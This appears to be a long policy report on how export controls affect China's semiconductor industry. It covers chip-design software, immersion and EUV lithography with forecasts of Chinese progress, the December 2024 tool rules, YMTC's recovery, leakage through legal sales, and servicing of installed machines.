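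Coverage measures whether a domestic tool exists, but designers may still prefer the foreign one. If Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have more than 80% of Chinese sales, the localisation rate is below 20%. Empyrean's 2025 revenue was 1.325 billion yuan, or about $200 million, according to CFi.CN's *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026). That is a fortieth of Synopsys's revenue. Cadence spends roughly $1.6 billion a year on research and development, eight times Empyrean's revenue.

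Empyrean's purchases suggest where the gaps are. *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company planned to buy control of Easy-Logic, which specializes in simplifying digital logic, for about $32.9 million. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that it has also recently made deals in verification and in placement and routing. In 2025 it took a stake of nearly 8% in S2C, which developed China's first large-scale emulator, according to TrendForce. Another Chinese company, Univista, already covers the full verification flow. Its founders came from Synopsys, Cadence and other leading firms, and it has launched nearly 40 products in five years, so some know-how has moved with people who left those firms.

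TrendForce described Chinese tools at the end of 2025 as spreading from the 28 nm node towards 14 nm. Liu said in October 2026 that the domestic platform covered half of the main process nodes and would probably reach 80% by the end of the year. Neither statement shows that a company could design a 7 nm accelerator with Chinese tools alone.

Huawei has had the strongest reason to replace American design software, because American suppliers have needed licences to serve it since it was added to the Entity List in 2019. *Empyrean Technology*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that Huawei announced domestic software for 14 nm chips in March 2023. That September, Huawei's new phone contained a 7 nm processor. Huawei may have designed the processor with older American software, Chinese tools or both, but four years on the list had not stopped it from designing for SMIC's best process.

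In November 2026, Huawei connected programs from several Chinese developers into a working tool chain and tested it on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). This is progress on the weakness Liu described, but one project is far from routine use across an industry.

Huawei's plans also make the software harder to write. Its proposed "Tau Law" would speed up chips by cutting the time signals take to travel inside them, which means changing devices, circuits and whole systems at the same time. The tools must then optimise all these levels together, and DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Tau Law exposes China's EDA gap* (2026) treats this as an area where China is weak. According to Cao's *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (2026), Chinese software companies have backed the plan,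 but analysts warned that ending American dominance would be far from easy.

Sales figures do not clearly show how much business has moved to Chinese suppliers. Excluding Ansys, Synopsys's revenue in China fell by 22% in its 2025 financial year, and its managers said that customers they could not supply were turning to local companies. But the Chinese sales of Cadence, its American rival, grew faster than Cadence had forecast in the same year, so some of the business Synopsys lost may have gone there.

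### Processor designs

Designers can also license an instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands) or a ready-made processor core that carries out those commands. Arm, a British company, sells both. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most advanced server cores to the Chinese company Alibaba because Arm expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

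Arm's designs are a minor chokepoint for AI. The parts of an accelerator that do the multiplication do not need them, and they are used mainly in the ordinary processors alongside. Companies can also use RISC-V, an open instruction set that has no fee and that no government can withdraw, but they must still design or buy a fast core and adapt their software.

### Verdict on the four measures

Enforcement takes little effort when the target is a whole country, since BIS needed only three letters to stop the main suppliers' sales to China. It takes more when regulators try to separate permitted buyers from forbidden ones. Leakage is probably high, but nobody can measure it well because a copied program or a foreign design office leaves no trace in customs records.

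Chip design software is harder to replace at more advanced nodes. A lasting ban would probably hurt Chinese designers modestly at 28 nm and much more at 7 nm, where their projects would take longer and more of their chips would fail. Huawei's experience suggests that getting around a ban takes about four years at 7 nm, but few Chinese companies have its money or engineers, and old American software may have helped it. Controls on emulators may stay effective longer than controls on programs, because emulators are physical and expensive, and Cadence and Synopsys supply nearly all of them.

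No one knows how long Chinese companies would take to get around controls on software for designing gate-all-around chips. The answer will matter little until one of them can get such a chip made, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the grounds on which foundries can accept advanced designs from restricted countries. Khan's proposal to use controls on design software as a backup to controls on manufacturing still looks right.

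## Lithography machines

A chip design is useful only to someone with a factory that can print it. In 2021 Khan rated EUV and immersion DUV machines as the most important chokepoints for China. China still has no EUV machine that can make chips, but its foundries produce 7 nm chips on immersion machines from ASML. In July 2026, news outlets reported that a Chinese company had begun building its own immersion machines. How much the restrictions deny China depends largely on how advanced a chip immersion machines can make, which is limited mostly by their optics.

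### How a scanner prints a pattern

Engineers call an advanced lithography machine a scanner. In an immersion scanner, laser light passes through a mask and then through a lens that shrinks the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size. The image falls on a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The mask and wafer slide in opposite directions past a narrow slit of light until the machine has exposed an area about the size of a large chip. The wafer then moves to the next area. After exposure, a liquid dissolves part of the photoresist, and an etching tool cuts the uncovered pattern into the material below. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers, aligning each with those beneath.

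The smallest feature that one exposure can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, including the angle of the lighting, the mask and the photoresist. Engineers can lower k1 by improving these, but SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives 0.25 as the physical limit. Typical values for the two kinds of machine give:

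- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 40 nm
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 = 13 nm

Immersion machines use water because NA cannot exceed 1 in air. A good dry lens, with an NA of 0.93, could not print features smaller than 58 nm with the same light.

Chipmakers usually quote the pitch, which is the width of a line plus the gap beside it, or twice the smallest feature. One exposure can therefore reach a pitch of about 80 nm with immersion DUV and 26 nm with EUV. Real chips fit these figures well. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that found several layers of wiring at 80–82 nm, about the limit for a single immersion exposure. TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV, and its finest wires have a pitch of 28 nm.

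EUV light is hard to work with because air and glass absorb it, so the whole light path has to be in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from tin droplets that a laser turns into plasma. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project, June 2026).

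### Multipatterning and its price

Fabs get below an 80 nm pitch with immersion machines by printing one layer in several passes. The simplest way is to divide the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. This halves the pitch to 40 nm, but only if the new lines land exactly between the old ones. If lines and gaps are meant to be 20 nm wide and the machine places the second set of lines 2.5 nm off, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm, and the wires no longer behave alike.

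Self-aligned patterning avoids part of this problem. The fab prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls of the lines. It then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. The wafer then has twice as many lines at half the pitch, and their positions depend on the thickness of the film instead of a second exposure. Repeating the process reduces the pitch to a quarter of the original, or 20 nm in theory. SemiAnalysis treats this quadruple patterning as the economic limit for DUV. Self-aligned patterning produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them to length, and it has to align those cuts in the ordinary way.

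Each pass also adds coating, etching, cleaning and measuring steps, so wafers spend longer in the fab and there are more opportunities for defects. If 30 additional steps each ruin 1% of the chips, only 0.99³⁰, or 74%, survive.

Writers disagree about how expensive it is to use multiple DUV passes in place of EUV. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* calls the economics punishing. SemiWiki, a site for chip engineers, argues that two DUV passes are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and that even four passes use just under 85% of the energy of one EUV exposure. Both can be right if double patterning is cheap and the cost rises with each further split, mostly through lost chips. TSMC's history supports this, since it began selling 7 nm chips made with immersion machines in 2018.

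### The restrictions

No EUV machine has entered China since the Dutch government stepped in at American urging in 2019. Chinese fabs could still buy immersion machines for several years after that. In September 2023, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion models, the NXT:2000i and its successors. The United States first imposed licensing on the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, and the Dutch government took over that licensing on 7 September 2024, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Japan, where Nikon is based, has required licences for advanced immersion machines since July 2023.

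The largest gap in these rules is ASML's NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. AI Futures Project notes that China has imported it in large numbers. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. SMIC's advanced fabs can no longer buy new immersion machines from ASML, but fabs that make older chips can still get the 1980Di under licence. The restriction therefore depends on who owns the machine and how they use it, and SMIC's overhead track between two fabs has already shown that such restrictions can be ineffective. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would close this route to the 1980Di.

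### What SMIC has made without EUV

By 2022, SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips made with its N+1 process. The next version, N+2, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor in 2023 and is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified a third process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 processor used in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC made the chip with equipment it had bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools.

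Ahmad and Wagner compared SMIC's N+3 process with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that, unlike N+3, uses EUV. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre and N6 fits 107.7 million. To reach that density, SMIC had to shrink the pitch of its finest wires to 32.5 nm, which takes quadruple patterning, while TSMC's pitch is about 40 nm. Comparing processes by the pitch of one layer is misleading, because a chip's density and speed depend on many layers. Intel's process is much denser overall than SMIC's, even though its newest laptop processors have a wider pitch of 36 nm at the same level.

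The finished chip's efficiency is less impressive than its density. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, making it over five times as efficient. Huawei's core design and the N+3 manufacturing process both contribute to the gap. TechInsights found N+3 substantially less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, which date from about 2020.

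Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows what share of N+3 chips work, because SMIC publishes neither yields nor wafer volumes for its advanced processes, and teardowns only examine chips that worked. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected N+3's very fine wires to cause significant yield problems, and TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 suits phones but not AI accelerators.

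Size explains much of that difference. The Kirin 9030 phone chip covers about 140 mm², and a large AI processor can be five times as big. If defects fall at random and 60% of the phone chips have none (an invented figure), then about 8% (0.6⁵) of the large chips would have none. Designers can switch off faulty parts of an accelerator and sell the rest, so the usable share would be higher, but a process that is profitable for phone chips can still be far too expensive for data-centre chips.

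SMIC can probably go beyond N+3. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+4 process with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. It would require quadruple patterning for at least one more layer of wiring, and probably two. They consider each change plausible alone but expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the step to N+3. SMIC has already been trying to reach 5 nm, apparently without a viable yield. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports experts' doubts that further advances would make economic sense. A government that wants the chips for strategic reasons may pay anyway, so poor yields are more likely to limit how many it gets than to stop it from trying.

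### China's own immersion machines

SMIC cannot buy ASML scanners for its advanced fabs, so it needs a Chinese scanner to expand production at 7 nm. For two decades the main candidate to supply one was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-backed company founded in 2002. SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab has put it into production use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that SMEE won a government contract in December 2025 for a much older type of scanner with an alignment error of 15 nm, compared with 2.5 nm for ASML's immersion machines. An error of 15 nm would nearly close a 20 nm gap between two wires. Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners for good reason, and in 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that they were "only theoretically usable".

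Yuliangsheng, a newer company founded in 2022 and one of the toolmakers around Huawei, has moved faster. By September 2025 SMIC was testing its immersion machine, which the Financial Times compared to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008 or 2009. Reports call it a 28 nm machine, which refers to the node it serves with single exposures and not to line width, since no immersion machine can print a 28 nm line in one pass. The Financial Times' sources, as reported by TrendForce, said SMIC has used the machine with multipatterning for 7 nm-class chips and expected much lower yields at 5 nm.

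In July 2026 the effort moved from prototypes to a first production run. Potkin (2026), reporting for Reuters, named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital that had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The name came from a single anonymous source, who said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. A day earlier, The Information had reported that the manufacturer planned about five machines for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as customers. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), Aishengna had delivered the first five by 30 July, but Reuters expected them later in the year.

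*China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Sterling) reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025. Five machines would be under 4% of that, and 20 would be about 15%. But ASML supplies the whole world, and a few dozen working scanners would add significant capacity in China. If 25 machines each exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time, they could process about 30,000 wafers a month at 40 immersion passes per wafer. That is enough for a substantial advanced fab, even though ASML's machines expose 330 wafers an hour. The difficulty is making passes accurate enough for a 7 nm layer, hour after hour. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or alignment, and nobody has shown the machine in public.

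Its reliance on Japanese parts is another weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan, and that delays at Japanese suppliers limited the 2026 run to about five machines. The plan for 2027 depends on Japan continuing to sell these parts or Chinese replacements appearing within months.

Demand, at least, is no longer the problem it was for SMEE. Chinese producers supplied only 18% of the lithography equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, mostly for packaging and older chips, but since the end of that year new fab capacity has had to use at least 50% domestic equipment. Fabs also fear losing access to ASML. Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center told Sterling, "For Chinese customers it may be this or nothing." Daily use in fabs will give engineers the data they need to improve the new machines, which SMEE never got.

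### The EUV prototype

China also has a machine that makes EUV light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project had completed it in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 3,000 researchers work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. As of July 2026, the machine had not exposed any wafers.

Much of the prototype is foreign. Its builders used parts salvaged from older ASML machines, parts made by ASML's suppliers that intermediary companies bought on second-hand markets, and parts from the Japanese scanner makers Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart to copy them. Former ASML employees also helped, and people in the project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without those employees' knowledge.

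ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, and the unit of the German company Carl Zeiss that makes the mirrors works only for ASML. A second-hand market might yield parts for one or two prototypes, which is enough for research but not for a product line. China would need well over a hundred machines to match the number ASML has already shipped.

Chinese teams are therefore developing their own light sources. A source built by a team under the former ASML scientist Lin Nan converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, short of the roughly 5.5% needed for commercial use. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, a sixth of the power of ASML's production sources. With weaker light, each exposure takes longer, so the machine prints fewer wafers. Researchers linked to Tsinghua University propose using a particle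 accelerator instead. It would need a ring 100–150 metres around and is still an academic project.

### Photoresist

Even with a complete domestic scanner, China would still need photoresist. Japanese companies dominate the supply of advanced photoresist. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) puts Chinese suppliers' share of photoresist for immersion machines below 1%. China has barely begun work on photoresist for EUV.

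Fabs use up photoresist, while a scanner bought in 2021 can print chips for decades with good maintenance. Photoresist also spoils after some months, so a buyer cannot store several years' supply. A Japanese embargo on photoresist would therefore limit the use of the ASML machines China already owns, which a ban on new machines cannot do. It would also remove most of the supply with only one government's consent. But photoresist is easier to smuggle than a scanner, and cutting off the type used in immersion machines could hurt fabs that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

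### How long China will need

AI Futures Project estimated when Chinese immersion machines might produce 7 nm chips in large-scale commercial use, and when Chinese EUV machines might do the same for 5 nm chips. It made two estimates for each milestone, both based on the history of the technology. The industry method starts from the year China began and adds the time the world's chip industry needed to go from early development to commercial production. The product method finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's current best, and adds the time ASML and its customers needed to get from that machine to the same milestone.

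| Machine and method | Interval in the past | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, industry | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion, industry | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018: 27 years | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion, product | Comparable ASML machine (2007) to the NXT:1980Di (2015): 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
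| Immersion, product | 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | American research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020): 23 years | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | Start of Huawei's push, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | Later ASML demonstration machine (2008) to 2020: 12 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
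| EUV, product | First ASML demonstration machine (2006) to 2020: 14 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The ranges are 2032–2038 for immersion, with midpoints near 2035, and 2037–2044 for EUV, with midpoints between 2038 and 2041. AI Futures Project offers these ranges as a baseline to adjust, because they rest almost entirely on one company's history. The 2033 figure also covers only the time until a capable machine existed, and leaves out the further time before anyone had used it to sell 7 nm chips.

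China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML did for several reasons. It knows which approaches worked, so it can skip xenon, which ASML tried before settling on tin. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML more than once. The third phase of the state's chip investment fund has about $48 billion to spend, and lithography is one of its targets. AI can already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and better models may speed up simulation and experiments, though the size of that speedup is one of the largest uncertainties in the forecast.

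SMIC's experience may matter even more for immersion. ASML's 11 years from 2007 to 2018 include the time its customers spent on several earlier nodes before anyone tried 7 nm. SMIC already has a 7 nm process running on ASML machines, so it can move one layer at a time to a Chinese scanner and compare the results. For immersion, the early end of the range therefore looks more likely than the late end.

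Other factors suggest a later date. ASML developed EUV with the world's best chipmakers, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and with suppliers that already led their fields, while China's optics suppliers mostly grew out of universities. Controls on other factory tools make it harder to test a new scanner at advanced nodes, and a single missing part or chemical can delay the whole machine.

The forecast came out a month before the Aishengna reports, which change it little. It assumed that China would have an equivalent of ASML's 2009 machine in commercial production by 2027. If Aishengna's machine is equivalent to the 2009 machine and arrived in 2026, China is 17 years behind ASML instead of 18, and the product method gives 2032–2035 instead of 2033–2036.

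UBS seems more optimistic about immersion. In 2026, its analysts expected China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines in two to five years, according to a TNW article citing Bloomberg. "High-volume manufacturing" could mean building many machines or using them to make many chips, and TNW doesn't specify a process node. Chinese scanners could be printing 28 nm chips in volume by 2030 and still be years from doing the same at 7 nm.

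The two forecasts for EUV nearly agree. The UBS analysts studied patents on light sources and lasers, and concluded that China was where ASML had been in 2004, 15 years before it mass-produced EUV machines. At the same pace from 2026, China would mass-produce them in 2041. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's machines fitted that description from 2006 to 2019, and the same 13-year gap would put Chinese mass production by about 2043.

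| Milestone | Date | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| First five or so immersion machines reach fabs for testing | 2026 | Reports on Aishengna |
| High-volume manufacturing of immersion machines, node not stated | 2028–2031 | UBS |
| Chinese immersion machines make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale | 2032–2038 | AI Futures Project |
| First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028, or more realistically 2030 | Beijing's target, and Reuters' sources |
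| Chinese EUV machines make 5 nm chips on a large commercial scale | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |

All of these could come true together. A Chinese fab buying a second batch of scanners after using the first would be a better early sign than any announcement.

### Verdict on the four measures

ASML has 98.7% of the world market for immersion machines, and Nikon has the rest. Under the price formula with an elasticity of 2, losing ASML alone would multiply a buyer's effective price by 77. No other layer so far comes close to that figure. Japan's rules also cover Nikon. Market share understates how well EUV can be replaced, since immersion machines can do the same job at 7 nm for a bearable price. Below 7 nm they become steadily worse, and no substitute for EUV is in sight for the densest chips.

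Controls on whole machines are easy to enforce. An immersion scanner costs close to $90 million, and ASML sells about 130 a year and knows where each one goes, so a few officials could keep track of them all. Enforcement is harder when the rules depend on which chips a fab makes, or when they cover components, because an export officer can hardly tell whether a second-hand mirror mount will end up in Shenzhen.

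No complete EUV machine has leaked. Most of the immersion machines SMIC uses to make its 7 nm chips were sold to China legally, so they count as a gap in the rules rather than leakage. Parts and former employees' knowledge do leak, which shortens China's development time but doesn't give it a machine it can use immediately.

The EUV ban delayed China at 7 nm by about four years, from 2019 until N+2 chips appeared in Huawei's phones. At 5 nm and beyond, the delay will be 18 to 25 years if the AI Futures Project's ranges are right. The 2023 rules on immersion machines may hold back new 7 nm capacity for 9 to 15 years, and older nodes for perhaps 5 to 8 if UBS is right. The rules would have been far more effective in 2021, when Khan proposed them, because between then and 2023 China imported many of the machines that now make its best chips.

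## Etching, deposition and inspection tools, and the servicing of installed machines

Each extra pass in multipatterning adds etching, deposition and measurement, so the EUV ban has made Chinese fabs more dependent on the tools that do this work. More companies sell these tools than sell scanners, and Chinese firms have come closer to matching the foreign versions. But every tool needs spare parts and skilled repair, so a government can also restrict the servicing of foreign tools that China already owns.

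### What the tools do

| Tool | What it does to the wafer | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Lays down thin films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron and Kokusai (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Etching | Cuts the printed pattern into the film or silicon below | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
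| Ion implantation | Fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts | Applied Materials and Axcelis (US), with smaller Japanese makers |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks widths, thicknesses and alignment | KLA (US), well ahead of Applied Materials and Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |
| Coating and developing | Spreads the photoresist and washes part of it away after exposure | Tokyo Electron, far ahead of Screen (Japan) |
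| Cleaning | Removes particles and residue between steps | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research |

An etching tool uses radio-frequency power to turn a gas into a plasma of charged particles. An electric field then drives the particles straight down into the parts of the wafer that the photoresist leaves bare. Shallow trenches are routine to etch, but memory chips need holes dozens of times deeper than they are wide. If such a hole bends or narrows, the memory cells at the bottom fail.

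A fab can hardly improve without inspection tools, even though they add nothing to the chip. If engineers learn only after 500 steps that a chip has failed, any of those steps could be the cause.

### The rules of December 2024

In 2022 BIS barred all of China from buying machines that are useful only for advanced chips. It also made a much longer list of machines that can make both old and new chips, and barred only advanced fabs and certain listed companies from buying them. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes how the rules of 2 December 2024 kept this structure and lengthened both lists. The countrywide list gained tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join stacked memory chips, among other additions. The longer list gained more types of ion implanter, among other things. BIS said many of the additions were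 meant to make multipatterning harder.

Most of the 140 organisations that BIS added to the Entity List were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. Earlier rules had dealt mainly with the fabs that use the tools, but these listings cut off the companies that might replace foreign toolmakers from American parts. Nearly every prominent Chinese toolmaker is now on the list. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* identifies AMEC, an etching specialist, as the main exception in December 2024.

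BIS also created two new foreign direct product rules. One bars a short list of advanced tools from all of China. The other, known as the Footnote 5 rule after a mark in the Entity List, bars a far longer list of tools from 16 organisations that work closely with Huawei, including several SMIC subsidiaries. Both can apply to any tool that contains a chip made with American equipment. For example, a South Korean deposition machine with no American parts can fall under American law because its controller contains a chip from a foundry that uses American etching tools. Since every modern tool contains chips, and almost every chip factory has American machines, the rules could in principle cover all the chipmaking equipment in the world.

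BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, on the understanding that those countries would apply equivalent controls. It left out South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel. A Japanese company that ships from a factory in Singapore gets no exemption, so moving production there would not free it from controls.

American toolmakers had already used that route. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compared the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China with recorded US exports of such machines to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times exports in 2024, which suggests that about two-thirds of the equipment sold in 2024 came from factories outside the United States. In 2020 the head of KLA told investors that the company expected a new rule to affect only the tools it made in California, not those it made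 in Israel or Singapore.

Only a few hundred BIS employees oversee all American exports, so BIS relies on sellers to check their customers. It gave them eight new warning signs to look for, such as a fab for older chips ordering equipment designed for advanced chips. But it also issues advisory opinions, mostly unpublished, on whether a fab counts as advanced. Industry sources told CSIS that these opinions had greatly expanded legal sales of tools to China.

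### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from Chinese companies in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The domestic share was over 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in inspection and measurement, and 18% in lithography. Estimates for 2023 range from 9.6% to 15%, so differences in counting may explain part of the rise, but the share has clearly grown.

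Greater localisation weakens a ban on new tools. If the coalition supplies 95% of imports and the elasticity is 2, the price formula predicts that prices rise by a factor of 7 at a localisation rate of 10%, but only 2.6 at 35%. The factor is about 3.5 for inspection tools and 2.3 for etching and deposition tools. A ban would hurt an advanced fab more than these figures suggest, because Chinese companies sell most of their tools for making older chips. An advanced fab also needs every kind of tool, so extra Chinese etchers can't make up for a missing inspection machine.

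The government requirement that new capacity use at least 50% domestic equipment will raise localisation rates further, though perhaps least where China is weakest. For example, a fab might spend 25% of its equipment budget on lithography and 12% on inspection (these shares are invented), with the domestic portion of each matching the 2025 localisation rates. It could then reach 50% overall by buying two-thirds of its other equipment from Chinese companies, while still importing most of its scanners and inspection tools.

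Naura, which makes deposition, etching and cleaning tools, has gained the most. Its revenue was 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. It was the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA, and its orders run into 2027. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker linked to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, three months after BIS listed it.

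Analysts disagree about whether the controls caused this growth. Rhodium Group argues that the controls accelerated China's drive to make its own tools. CSIS points out that the drive began before the controls. A Chinese government roadmap from 2015 aimed for a 30% localisation rate in tools for 14–20 nm chips by 2025, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Chinese toolmakers' spending on research also grew more slowly after 2021 than before. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without being prompted by American export controls.

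The 2025 figures, which appeared after both analyses, support Rhodium's view on sales. Chinese fabs had long preferred foreign tools, but fear of losing them led the fabs to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which subsidies alone had not achieved. CSIS may still be right about technology, because the fabs' willingness to buy Chinese tools doesn't mean those tools work at 7 nm. In late 2024, Rhodium judged that Naura and AMEC were well behind the leaders and that Chinese makers of advanced inspection tools were at a very early stage.

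### The case of YMTC

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and data centres. Its chips stack memory cells in many layers, so making them depends more on deep etching and uniform deposition than on fine lithography. YMTC is therefore a good test of whether a company can do without foreign etching and deposition tools.

YMTC began preparing to do without American technology in 2019, when no significant American control applied to it. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked full time on removing that technology from its production. By 2022 Apple was planning to buy YMTC's memory for iPhones. That December BIS put YMTC on the Entity List under unusually broad restrictions, partly because it had spent years helping Chinese toolmakers develop alternatives to American machines. CSIS credits American controls with reversing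 China's progress in NAND, but leaves open how long the setback would last.

YMTC did recover. In early 2025 TechInsights found that one of its new chips on sale had more than 200 layers of cells, which put it close to the world's best. Later that year the trade press reported that the company planned a trial production line using only Chinese tools. A trial line can show whether the tools work together, but it gives little evidence of the cost or quality of volume production.

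The recovery also does not prove that Chinese tools were good enough. Industry sources told CSIS that YMTC still obtained most American equipment after its listing, through shell companies and above all through its subsidiary XMC. BIS added XMC to the Entity List in December 2024 but let it keep buying many tools for older chips under a new licence exception. YMTC therefore produced its main output with a mixture of stockpiled, diverted and Chinese machines. In March 2026 the heads of YMTC, Naura and Empyrean and a co-founder of SMIC called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

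### How restricted factories still got foreign tools

Many of the sales that helped restricted companies were legal, including sales of tools that BIS licensed for SMIC. The House Select Committee on the CCP's investigative report, *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), criticised rules that barred certain Chinese companies from buying a machine but let anyone else in China buy it. Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of advanced tools in 2024, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025).

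American rules also left openings for foreign competitors. As Washington tightened its restrictions on American toolmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*. Five such companies, including SMIC and YMTC, were among the top 30 customers of all five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Washington needed one main ally to restrict lithography tools, but for etching and deposition it needs at least Japan and the Netherlands, as well as South Korea for some deposition tools.

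These legal sales are gaps in the rules. Diversion counts as leakage, and it is harder to measure because the same machine can often make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of buying tools for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm. Checking how a machine is used requires access to the fab, and IAPS notes that BIS can inspect Chinese sites only with the Chinese authorities' permission.

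Chinese fabs also bought ahead of the controls. Between the first quarters of 2022 and 2024, the average price of ASML's non-EUV scanners rose by about 20% worldwide, while that of lithography systems imported into China rose by more than 200%. Rhodium Group attributes most of the difference to a shift towards more advanced machines, and found the same pattern in several other types of tool. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many machines were probably not yet installed, so output can keep growing for years after a ban on new sales.

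Applied Materials has received the largest penalty of any toolmaker so far. BIS (2026) announced a settlement of about $252 million in February 2026, the second-highest penalty in its history. This was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The company's South Korean subsidiary had finished assembling ion implanters and shipped them to SMIC units without the required licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty*. The case covered 56 exports or attempted exports, ending in July 2022.

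Even the maximum fine may not deter a seller who expects to escape detection. If half the $126 million price of the goods had been profit (a share assumed for illustration), the company would have made $63 million on the sales. The maximum fine is four times that, so the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of a penalty is above one in four. BIS imposed this penalty three and a half years after the last shipment.

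### Servicing and spare parts

A toolmaker's engineers install its machines, calibrate them, replace worn parts and update their software. They also help customers get more working chips from each wafer. Before October 2022, this help sometimes included paid research on advanced processes for Chinese fabs. The 2022 licensing rule for Americans restricted such help, but toolmakers could still service fabs that make older chips.

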